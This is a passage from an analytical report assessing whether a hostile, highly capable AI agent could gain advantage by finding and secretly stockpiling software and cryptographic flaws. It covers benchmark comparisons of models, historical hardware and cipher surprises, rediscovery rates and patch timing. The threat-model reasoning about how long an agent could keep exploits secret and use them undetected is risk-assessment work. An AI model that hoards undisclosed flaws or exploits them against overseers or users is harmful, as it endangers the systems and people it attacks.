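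### Would more time have been enough?

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment on ExploitGym in which they gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six hours per flaw instead of two. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits within the first half hour and made almost no progress after that, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after the second hour.

The extra hours did not help Opus 4.6 close any of the gap with Mythos Preview, as they should have if Mythos Preview were simply faster. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview can exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 can't, though the comparison covers only exploitation and only that one weaker model. However, Opus 4.6 had one long attempt, and HoF-Bench showed how much fresh attempts can add. Dividing the six hours into a dozen separate tries would have been a fairer test of the weaker model.

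The models also succeeded on different flaws. In the two-hour runs, Mythos Preview exploited 56 flaws that no other model did, but GPT-5.5, despite its lower total, exploited 26 that no other model did. The weaker models exploited four that both leaders missed. If the models differed only in speed, the stronger one should have exploited nearly every flaw that the weaker one did. Some of the mismatch must be luck, since each model had only one attempt per flaw. Wang and colleagues think the models also approach the problems differently. If so, an attacker or defender with several different models has an advantage over one with a single, slightly better model.

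Cheng and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's models could both find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, small programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They gave the models 12 contracts that attackers had robbed in 2026, after the models' training data ended, and allowed eight tries at each. Only Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, taking a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. On one contract, every other model failed all eight tries. Giving each model the same number of tries makes this a better comparison than most, but a smart contract is tiny beside an operating system. A model that failed may also have found the flaw but been unable to exploit it.

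Any advantage a more capable model has may not last long. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on 100 tasks from an internal exploitation test. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 4% of its trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, never succeeded. That was in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM's developer had caught up with much of Mythos Preview's ability by building a better model, and more attempts with GLM-5.2 might never have achieved the same.

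### Is the advantage in finding mostly speed?

Better searching has increased the number of security reports that the Linux kernel's developers receive. Willy Tarreau, who works on the kernel and leads development of the network program HAProxy, described the change in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in April. The kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week over the following year, though much of the increase was worthless AI output, and then to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Most of the new reports were correct. For the first time, the list was also getting duplicate reports every day, in which different people had found the same flaw.

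These duplicates are what one would expect if larger models mainly find the same flaws faster. If each better model found its own set of flaws, people using different tools would rarely report the same ones. But duplicates only show where people's searches overlap. A flaw that only one very capable model could find would produce a single report, and nothing on the mailing list would show that other models would have missed it.

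Other evidence fits the view that the advantage is mostly speed. Cheap models in HoF-Bench recovered most of what Aisle's analyser had found. Other AI tools had searched curl before Mythos Preview did, and Daniel Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos found more advanced problems than they had. Even Mozilla's enthusiastic assessment, reprinted in LWN's *Firefox*, is that the model can find every kind of flaw that humans can, which amounts to parity with the best human researchers.

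The surge in disclosures after Mythos Preview's release is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were searching far more. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

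The best evidence against the speed view comes from flaws in C code. Eleven flaws went undetected in forty runs each by ten models, and nine of those flaws were in C. Three of the six Mythos-linked flaws, also in C, went undetected despite everything David and Gervais tried. Anthropic says that generally available models "can't find the most sophisticated vulnerabilities" that Mythos Preview can, but it developed Mythos, so it has an interest in the claim, and it offers no controlled comparison.

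On balance, the experiments show that more capable models' advantage in finding web application flaws is mostly speed. In C code, the weaker models' failures could reflect a real limit on what they can find or just small budgets. The evidence that more capable models can do what weaker ones can't is considerably stronger for exploiting flaws, where extra time gained Opus 4.6 almost nothing.

### The comparison that nobody has published

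A direct test of whether a strong model finds flaws that a weak one misses would give both the same entire project, the same amount of money to spend, and no hint about where to look. Researchers would then raise the weak model's budget to see whether its list of confirmed flaws ever caught up. None of these experiments does this. HoF-Bench and the Mythos-linked test both give the model the names of the files to examine. Mozilla scanned a real program, Firefox, with two generations of model, but it used different releases and didn't publish the budgets. Epoch AI could find no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models.

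Anthropic reported in November that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Experts working with GPT-6 Astra had it search a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and built complete attacks from them. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have found the same flaws with ten times the budget, so we can't tell from this result whether Astra can find flaws that Sol can't or just finds the same ones for less money.

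Even in a perfect version of this test, researchers could confirm only flaws that are already known or new ones they can understand. The experiments can measure how far today's best systems are ahead of weaker ones, but they contain no example of a flaw that every existing system and every human expert would miss.

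## Could it use kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of?

Every count and experiment so far has concerned kinds of flaw that people already understand, such as missing checks and memory errors. The strongest form of the premise, which goes beyond this evidence, is that a much more intelligent agent would find a kind of weakness nobody has thought of. Defenders could then fix every known type of flaw and still be highly vulnerable. Bostrom's comparison of humans to beetles suggests something like this, since a beetle cannot prepare for insecticide.

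The idea is less far-fetched than it sounds. Whole kinds of flaw have gone unnoticed for years in machines that almost everyone used.

### Two surprises in hardware

In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues described the problem now called Rowhammer, in which repeatedly reading one part of a memory chip can change the data stored next to it. They found the fault in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested from three major manufacturers, including every one made in 2012 and 2013. The industry already knew of the effect as a reliability problem, and Intel had applied for patents on remedies in 2012, but hardly anyone had treated it as a security threat. In 2015 Google researchers showed that an attacker could use it to take over a computer. Manufacturers built defences into the next generation of memory, but in 2020 academic researchers got past them on 13 of the 42 modules they tried.

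Spectre and Meltdown, which became public on 3 January 2018, affected even more machines. Processors save time by starting work that may turn out not to be needed, and this can leave traces of secret data. Meltdown potentially affected almost every Intel processor made since 1995, and Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, which together ran most of the world's computers and phones. Google's Jann Horn had told the chip makers in June 2017, giving them seven months to prepare. Their fixes slowed some machines down, and Intel had to withdraw an early update that made computers restart. Researchers kept finding related flaws for years.

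Three teams found Meltdown independently and two found Spectre, all within about a year, although the underlying design was more than twenty years old. Once the necessary ideas were known, several people combined them. An agent that thought of such a flaw in 2005 might have been the only one to know about it for a decade, but by 2017 other people were finding it too.

The public record contains no major attack that depended on Rowhammer, Spectre or Meltdown. Security firms soon collected samples of code that experimented with Spectre and Meltdown, and a working Spectre exploit turned up in 2021. The record may be incomplete, because an attack using Meltdown would probably leave nothing in a computer's ordinary logs. Still, attackers had much easier options, including stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws. A more capable agent might find the hardware flaws easier to use, since the experiments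 with AI models showed the clearest advantage in exploiting flaws.

### A method of attack that stayed secret

The best historical example of a few people knowing about a kind of flaw that others had not thought of comes from cryptography, the design and breaking of ciphers. In 1974 an IBM team working on the cipher that became the United States government's standard discovered a powerful general method for attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, already knew of the method, and both kept it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990, and several other ciphers of the period proved weak against it. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the earlier discovery only in 1994.

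So a small group knew about a class of attack about sixteen years before the rest of the world did. IBM used it to strengthen its own cipher, and what the NSA did with it is not public. Far fewer people worked on ciphers in the 1970s than do now, which probably made the secret easier to keep.

### Ciphers depend on unproven assumptions

Banks, browsers and messaging services depend on ciphers to keep data private and to check who sent it. Many of the most important ciphers depend on a mathematical problem that seems too hard to solve. RSA, a method from 1977 that is still widely used, would fail if someone could quickly find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. Nobody has proved that this is hard. Cryptographers trust RSA because many clever people have looked for a fast method and failed, but their failure is weaker evidence that a mind much better at mathematics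 would fail too.

In October 2026 AI systems showed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a widely held assumption about how hard some problems are to compute, was false. ETH concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Solving the puzzle means finding out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ steps, and better methods had reduced this to about 1.307ⁿ. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999, conjecturing that the time any method needs in the worst case grows exponentially with *n*.

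OpenAI released a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October, and the proof checker Lean verified it. Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of it ten days earlier with no human input. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), Impagliazzo calls the first version that OpenAI sent to outside experts "completely unreadable". People were soon able to understand the result, though, because by late November there was a simpler refutation, which *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) presents.

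This matters a great deal to theorists but, so far, very little to anyone trying to break a cipher. In a passing remark on his blog, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's method as taking time that grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*) (Aaronson 2026). For a million switches, the square root of the natural logarithm of *n* is about 3.7. Taken at face value, the formula then gives about 1.309ⁿ steps, which is no better than the old method, and the improvement appears only with larger puzzles.

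Even that overstates the new method's practical usefulness. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the original paper's settings to work out when the algorithm stops trying every possibility. The more efficient of its two versions still tries them all on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input that large, so this algorithm poses no practical threat to security, though later ones may have a lower threshold.

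ETH also differs from what ciphers need because it is about the hardest possible puzzles, whereas a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. An attack that takes less than exponential time need not make a cipher unusable. RSA has faced such attacks since the early 1980s, and its users responded by choosing longer keys. Knodel (2026) makes the general point in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening an assumption about hardness does not necessarily break a cipher built on it.

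Even so, within about a month researchers had used the refutation to build slightly faster attacks, for ordinary computers, on a family of problems called structured lattices. Several of the newest ciphers depend on that family.

### The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026

Those newest ciphers exist because of an older surprise, Peter Shor's discovery in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA. Nobody has built one that large. Recht (2026) writes in *Cryptopocalypse* that 32 years later we are still using RSA and engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 on a quantum computer. As a precaution, the United States standards institute, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" ciphers meant to resist such machines. The most widely used is ML-KEM. The security firm Trail of Bits lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the products that support it (Ryan 2026, *Answering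 your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a companion standard for digital signatures. Aaronson first concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that people could no longer consider these problems hard for quantum computers. He saw no imminent danger, because the attack needs a quantum computer and enormous computing resources, and because services generally combine the new ciphers with older ones. After the paper came out, he added in an update that the resources needed also grow exponentially with one of the lattice's dimensions (reproduced in Tsai, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, 2026).

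The clearest estimate of how much computation the attack needs comes from CIRG, a panel of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are still impractical. The new algorithm outperforms them only when one dimension of the lattice becomes extremely large, and both standards fix that dimension at 256. CIRG expects the attack to improve. It also reports that some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for ciphers built on unstructured lattices.

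Two days later ONCD, NSA and CISA, three American federal bodies responsible for cybersecurity, disclosed something potentially more serious: American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these "have always existed". The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

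Neither the companies nor the government will name the affected ciphers. Soghoian (2026) criticises this silence in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The ciphers are presumably among the older public-key ones that post-quantum methods replace, since the recommended remedy is to move to those methods. Outsiders cannot tell how much weaker the ciphers are, or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. If it would not, Recht's joke about quantum computers gives no reassurance. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they spoke before the companies' statement and without the details.

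The companies' plans suggest they take the matter seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward the replacement of their own ciphers, which is expensive and disruptive work, from several years away to the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order issued earlier in 2026 had already moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030.

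This is the best evidence so far for the bold form of the premise. In months, AI models found weaknesses that had survived decades of human study. A hostile agent that found them first would not have reported them, and it might have been able to exploit them undetected, because copying encrypted messages and decrypting them elsewhere leaves no trace on the sender's computer. Replacing a cipher also takes much longer than patching a program, since every system that uses the cipher has to change.

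However, two companies made discoveries of this kind separately and at about the same time, as they had with ETH. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that laboratories outside America are also doing research. An agent would have been alone in knowing about such a weakness only if it were well ahead of every other strong AI, or if the others were not looking.

Defenders can also prepare for mathematical surprises without knowing what they will be. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine two ciphers built on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each cipher had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The failures would not be fully independent, because an exceptionally good mathematician might well break both, but the attacker would still have a second problem to solve.

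### Rules outside computers

Schneier's warning about AI hackers covers tax codes, financial markets and elections, because he thinks people can hack any system of rules by following the rules in a way that defeats their purpose. His example of a simple mistake is the American tax law of 2017, which accidentally taxed some payments to the families of dead soldiers as earned income. This was a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could gain from it. A loophole is a vulnerability because people can gain from it, as large technology companies did for years when they combined Irish and Dutch tax rules to avoid tax on their profits. In that case, no single country's law contained the whole mistake.

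Schneier worries that an AI could read all the world's tax laws together and find thousands of such combinations. People miss them partly because there is too much to read, so a large part of the AI's advantage would be speed. Some of it might also come from considering every country's rules at once, which no accountant can do.

Fixing laws can take even longer than replacing ciphers. Ireland closed its loophole to new companies in 2015 but let existing users keep it until 2020. But a court, unlike a computer, can refuse to honour a trick that obeys the letter of the rules. An AI using loopholes would also need companies, bank accounts and people willing to act for it, all of which officials can investigate or freeze. Exploiting social rules therefore looks like a promising way to gain money and influence, but a poor way to seize power suddenly. Schneier also expects that legislators could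 use the same kind of AI to test a bill for loopholes before passing it.

### Can anyone test a claim about unimagined flaws?

A sceptic can object that no evidence could count against the claim that the agent could use new kinds of flaw. If researchers search a system and find none, a defender of the claim can always reply that the researchers were not intelligent enough. The same reasoning would show that a superintelligence could read minds or walk through walls. It gives no reason to expect one outcome over another, so it cannot justify confidence that the agent would win.

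People usually answer this question with a base rate from past surprises. Rowhammer, the Spectre and Meltdown pair, and the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 make three in thirteen years, or about one every four years. If they kept arriving at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next decade would be about 92%. Three events are too few to establish the rate, and the count depends on what qualifies as a new kind of flaw. But it would be rash to assume that the surprises are over. Even a program with a machine-checked proof of correctness is exposed to new kinds of flaw, because the proof depends on assumptions about how the hardware behaves.

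But the premise requires a surprise that a single agent finds alone, can use widely and can keep using. None of the three surprises is known to fit that description. This does not show that such a discovery is impossible or even very rare. If one surprise in three fit the description, we would still see three in a row that didn't about 30% of the time. The public record also leaves out discoveries while someone is keeping them secret, as differential cryptanalysis shows, and those are the discoveries that matter most here.

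History is more useful as evidence against calling such flaws "unimaginable". Only a small circle of people had imagined these weaknesses in advance, but specialists understood each published one soon after seeing it. The weaknesses were surprising because people had relied on unchecked assumptions, such as that reading one part of a memory chip doesn't change the data in neighbouring parts. An agent that found flaws humans could not understand even after an attack would be new, and past surprises provide no base rate for it.

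Evidence from AI searches could eventually help answer this question. The flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox and curl seem to have been of familiar kinds, while the surprises of 2026 came from mathematics. To estimate how common such weaknesses are, we need to know how many systems the models attacked without success, as well as how many they broke. CIRG has asked the AI companies to publish what they tried, which ciphers their models failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

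## How often do others find the same flaw?

A secret flaw gives an attacker an advantage only until somebody else finds it. If the software's maker finds it or a researcher reports it, the maker patches it and the attacker loses a way in. If a rival attacker finds it, the first attacker can still use it but loses its advantage over the rival. The priority claim, that others will not find and fix the agent's flaws first, therefore depends on how often two or more parties independently find the same flaw, which is called rediscovery or collision.

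Most research on rediscovery comes from a debate about whether governments should keep software flaws secret. Intelligence agencies withhold some of the flaws they find so that they can use them for spying, which leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. If other people rarely find the same flaws, this secrecy does the public little harm. An AI with a private store of flaws would be in much the same position, so the measurements are useful here too. Two research teams published estimates in 2017 that differed by a factor of about three.

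### One group's secret exploits

In the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits from a real research group they call BUSBY. The data ran from 2002 to 2016, and they thought it fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. They counted an exploit as dead if someone else had since made the underlying flaw public.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* reports figures that people often mix up. The best known is that about 5.7% of a stockpile of exploits dies in a year. The researchers divided the 14 years into one-year periods, removed the dead exploits after each period, and took the median share that died. With 90-day periods, the median was 0.87%.

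The 40% figure is the share of the collection that had died by the end of the study, with nothing removed along the way. It is not the chance that an exploit dies within 14 years, because an exploit from 2003 had been at risk for over a decade and one from 2013 for about three years.

The mean life of 6.9 years is the average time from BUSBY's discovery of a flaw to its public disclosure. Many exploits were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart fitted a curve to 127 exploits with usable dates and extrapolated it. Given their margin of error, the mean could be between 5.4 and 8.8 years.

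The yearly loss figure of 5.7% is probably too low for a newly found flaw. The fitted curve assumes a constant risk of death, and at that constant risk a mean life of 6.9 years implies a loss of about 13.5% a year. The raw data also point to the higher rate, since a quarter of the 127 exploits died within about a year and a half, and only about 9% would have died by then at 5.7% a year. Part of the gap probably comes from the method. The 5.7% is a median, which gives no extra weight to the worst years, and the yearly periods included exploits whose fate was unknown.

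All of these figures leave out private rediscoveries. If BUSBY and a foreign intelligence agency both held a flaw and neither disclosed it, the study counted it as secret. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare two rival stockpiles but could not get the data. On the other hand, some exploits need several flaws, and discovering any one of them could stop the exploit from working, which makes the lifetimes look shorter than those of single flaws. RBS (2017), a security firm that keeps its own database of flaws, objected that nobody outside the project could check the results because the data were secret.

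### The Harvard estimate and its correction

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined flaws that people had reported to software makers. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if a different person or organisation had also reported it. The original July abstract, reproduced in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017), covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the share rediscovered within a year at 15% to 20%. It also suggested that other people's rediscovery of the NSA's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use.

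CyberSecPolitics' blog post *Something is very wrong with Belfer bug* (2017) soon found a serious problem with the data for Google's Chrome browser. The paper had counted 468 of 3,397 flaws as rediscovered, but in most of these cases Google's automated testing had reported the same flaw twice. The critic thought perhaps 45 of the flaws, or 1.3% of the total, were real rediscoveries. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted the error. They also withdrew the claim about the NSA, because nobody outside the agency knows what kind of flaws it holds.

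They then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and published these results in October:

| Software | Serious flaws | Found by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The corrected Chrome figure is still about eight times the critic's, partly because they counted different things. The critic kept only duplicates with CVE numbers, while Herr and colleagues also included flaws found by both Google's automated testing and an outsider. Including those flaws makes sense for estimating how long a flaw stays secret, because Google can patch a flaw just as well when a machine finds it.

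A larger study supports a figure of around 10% for browsers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined 25,358 security reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox. Among flaws in the versions that ordinary users run, 8.6% of those in Chromium and 9.3% of those in Firefox had been found by more than one party.

None of these percentages is really an annual rate, even though Herr and colleagues compare theirs with RAND's. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is public, so the count usually stops there. Atefi and colleagues found that patches took an average of 81 days for Chromium and 74 for Firefox. Rediscoveries also tend to come early. In the Harvard data, more than 60% of Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Within three months, other people had found 9.5% of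 the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, compared with RAND's figure of 0.87% over 90 days.

A gap that large must come mostly from differences between the samples. Chrome, Android and Firefox are popular programs whose makers pay for reports, so many people search them for any flaw they can find. BUSBY's researchers were skilled professionals looking for flaws they could use in working exploits, and they may have searched in places or used methods that most people did not.

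The Harvard data have errors in both directions. Bounty hunters sometimes report a flaw twice under different names, which raises the measured rate, while quick patches and poor records lower it. In 2014, a Google researcher and the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL's code for years, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the data don't count this rediscovery.

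Flaws that an AI chose for their usefulness in attacks would probably resemble BUSBY's more than Harvard's. A group called the Shadow Brokers exposed part of a real government stockpile when it leaked NSA tools. Herr and colleagues say that, of five serious flaws in the leak, others had already found one in use and its maker had patched it. That is 20%, but with only five flaws and no fixed period, it is very weak evidence of the true rate.

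### What happens to a hundred secrets

Suppose that an agent holds 100 secret flaws and finds no more. If others find 5.7% of them in a year, about 94 remain exclusive. If others find 20%, 80 remain. Over longer periods the difference becomes much larger, assuming that the rate stays the same:

| Yearly loss | Left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's yearly figure) | 94 | 75 | 56 |
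| 13.5% (implied by RAND's mean life) | 87 | 48 | 23 |
| 20% (upper end of Harvard's first estimate) | 80 | 33 | 11 |

Even the highest of these rates would not hinder an attacker who acts within a few months and has spare flaws. The agent needs only one way into a particular system, so losing 20 flaws out of 100 may make no difference if several of the others work there. Losses matter more to an attacker whose plan depends on particular flaws. If an exploit requires three secret flaws at once, the chance that all three are still secret after a year is about 84% at the lowest rate and 51% at the highest.

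The agent could also keep searching to replace the flaws it loses. If it found 50 new flaws a year and lost 20% of its stock to rediscovery each year, the stock would level off at 250, because at that size it would lose 50 a year.

The agent might find it hard to tell which flaws would stay secret. Ablon and Bogart compared exploits by type of flaw, target system, access to source code and type of attack, and none reliably predicted a long or short life. However, too few of the exploits had died to rule out real differences. Atefi and colleagues, with far more data, found that some types of flaw were significantly more likely to be found again by someone else.

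### Duplicates within days

The studies from 2017 and 2023 cover a time when people mostly searched for flaws with conventional tools. By spring 2026 many were using language models, and software maintainers were noticing that different people kept reporting the same flaws.

On 29 April, Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat wrote to a public mailing list on open-source security that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws before fixes were public. The Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that different groups were sending in duplicates "within a few days" (Greg KH, 2026, *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). A week later, his colleague Willy Tarreau wrote that the same flaw was being reported up to three times in two days (Tarreau, 2026, *Documentation: security-bugs*).

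Bagnall (2026), a developer of Samba, which lets Linux computers share files with Windows ones, described a similar experience on the same mailing list. He estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once, and added that the invalid reports were each invalid in their own way. If that is generally true, people using these tools report the same real flaws much more often than the same imaginary ones.

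ROI AI (2026), a firm that reports flaws it finds with AI, disagreed with others on the list, writing that it had seen "little evidence" of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate.

At Samba's rate, the chance that twelve reports in a row would all be new is about 3%. This assumes that a third of valid flaws are reported exactly twice and the rest once, so every three flaws produce four reports, one of them a duplicate. But the project may not have finished checking the firm's reports, and it may attract fewer searchers than Samba or the kernel. The maintainers are also better placed than a researcher to notice duplicates, because they see everyone's reports.

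Bagnall's third is a rough share of reported flaws, not an annual rate, and the time in which a second report could arrive varies from flaw to flaw. Suppose that fixes took a month and that others found a third of the flaws in that time. If others kept finding a third of the remaining flaws each month, they would find over 99% within a year. If instead that third included all the easy flaws and nobody could find the rest, the figure after a year would still be 33%. The early clustering in the browser data suggests a figure between these two, but we can't work out where from the Samba estimate alone.

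Some duplicate reports describe flaws that were already public, so they don't threaten a secret. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* describes kernel maintainers directing people to fixes made weeks earlier.

### The dispute over embargoes

When a researcher reports a flaw, the researcher and the software's maker often agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret while the maker prepares a fix. An embargo makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime. Duplicate reports have led some maintainers to conclude that this is no longer true of flaws found with AI.

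Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, argued in his exchange with Tarreau that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools is by definition not secret. He wanted such bugs to go to public mailing lists. The kernel's *Security bugs* documentation now similarly tells people to treat any bug they found with AI assistance as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day".

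Embargoes leaked before language models became good at finding flaws. *Vulnerability embargos are dead* (Jericho, 2026) lists several that failed. During the Meltdown and Spectre embargo, one company put its fixes in a public code repository before the agreed date, hoping nobody would recognise them as security fixes. OpenBSD's developers broke the KRACK embargo by publishing fixes before other makers were ready.

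Bagnall still sees a good reason to coordinate fixes, even if keeping the flaw secret has become harder. Language models also make it easier to build an exploit from a published patch or announcement. If one maker releases its fix early, attackers can use it to build an exploit against everyone still waiting for theirs. He doubts that every project needs the same rules, since some programs update themselves and others take months of planning to upgrade.

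Neither side has direct evidence about attackers. A duplicate report shows that two people who wanted to help found the same flaw. An attacker who found it would not have reported it, so more people may have found it than the maintainers know. Treating these flaws as public is a reasonable precaution, but the duplicates do not show how often criminals or spies also know about them.

### Too few flaws or too many similar searchers?

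The rise in duplicates might mean that few flaws are left or that everyone is searching in the same way. These explanations have very different consequences for an agent much more capable than other searchers.

Some of the rise would have happened anyway because more people are searching. Ten searchers form 45 pairs that could find the same flaw, and twenty form 190, so doubling the searchers roughly quadruples the opportunities for a duplicate. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites an earlier study that found this kind of effect during the Covid-19 pandemic, when more people took up bug hunting and valid duplicates increased disproportionately.

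The number of new flaws found in the Linux kernel and curl rose in 2026, when it should have been falling if few flaws were left. How often searchers as similar as these find the same flaws is a poor measure of how many remain.

Older data also suggest that collisions cluster on the flaws that are easiest to find. If every serious flaw in Chrome had been equally likely to attract further reports, only about 6% of the rediscovered flaws would have had two or more duplicates. Herr and colleagues found that about 20% did. Slow patches could explain some of this, since they leave more time for duplicates to arrive. But the pattern would also arise if a small group of flaws were easy to find and a much larger group were rarely found. Atefi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the timing of rediscoveries, which fell sharply after the first few days and then continued at a low rate for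 a long time.

Searchers with different methods find different flaws. In Chromium, Google's own staff and machines most often reported code that read or wrote outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory after the program had finished with it. The flaws that attackers exploited differed from both. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component that outside researchers rarely reported on, although Atefi and colleagues could identify only 18 exploited Firefox flaws.

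Language models have probably made different searchers more likely to find the same flaws. Torvalds blamed the kernel's duplicate reports on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. In HoF-Bench, models from different companies often found the same flaws. But someone using a language model can still miss a particular flaw. David and Gervais found that weaker models repeatedly missed the flaws linked to Mythos Preview.

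So the duplicates seem to arise more because searchers are similar and some flaws are easy to find than because few flaws remain. If few remained, even a very unusual agent would struggle to keep many to itself, because other people would soon find most of them. But if the duplicates come mainly from similar searchers finding easy flaws, such an agent would lose the flaws that everyone else is finding but might keep the others for years.

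The kernel developers allowed for this possibility. Torvalds excluded "magical special hardware and nation-state level efforts" from his argument. Tarreau thought his rule was "only 99.9% true", because someone might put so much work into guiding a model that nobody else would repeat the effort. He added that most people who believed they had done something exceptional had not. An agent that really could find flaws beyond others' reach would be an exception to the rule.

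The steady losses in the table assume that other searchers stay about as capable as they are now. If an agent were much more capable, others might find few of its best flaws until they had a similar model, and then find many within weeks. If rivals usually caught up within months, as GLM-5.3 largely did with Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation, the agent's lead over the next best searcher would be a better guide to how long its secrets would last than any rediscovery rate from 2017.

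## How quickly are flaws attacked, and how quickly are they fixed?

When somebody else finds and reports a software flaw that an agent has kept secret, the agent can keep using it on each affected system until the software's maker writes a fix and the system's owner installs it. The priority claim could therefore be true even if others find every flaw the agent has kept secret. But slow repairs help every attacker who knows about a flaw, so they do not necessarily give the agent an advantage over its rivals.

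### Attacks that begin before the fix

Security firms measure attackers' speed by time-to-exploit, the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. It is negative when the attack comes first. Google and its incident-response firm, Mandiant, put the average at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, infers that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

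It does not follow that attackers typically start a week before the fix, because a few extreme cases can pull an average below zero. Suppose that attackers use ten flaws. For eight of them, the first attack comes 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 14 and 22 days after the fix, which adds up to 70 days. The other two are zero-days that attackers use in secret for 60 and 80 days before the makers release a fix, which adds up to −140. The average is then:

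(70 − 140) / 10 = −7 days

Attacks began after the fix in eight cases out of ten, and the median is 5.5 days after it. If the makers had found and patched the two zero-days after ten days of secret use, the average would have been 5 days after the fix, even though the attackers were just as fast.

Google's real sample probably has a larger share of zero-days than this. Google counted 127 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review of zero-days (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90. If those 90 are among the 127, about 71% of the exploited flaws were zero-days, and the median was negative too.

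The average can also fall without attackers getting any faster. If a maker takes two weeks longer to write a fix and attackers start on the same day as before, time-to-exploit drops by two weeks. It also drops when investigators get better at tracing an attack back to its beginning. The average leaves out flaws that nobody attacks.

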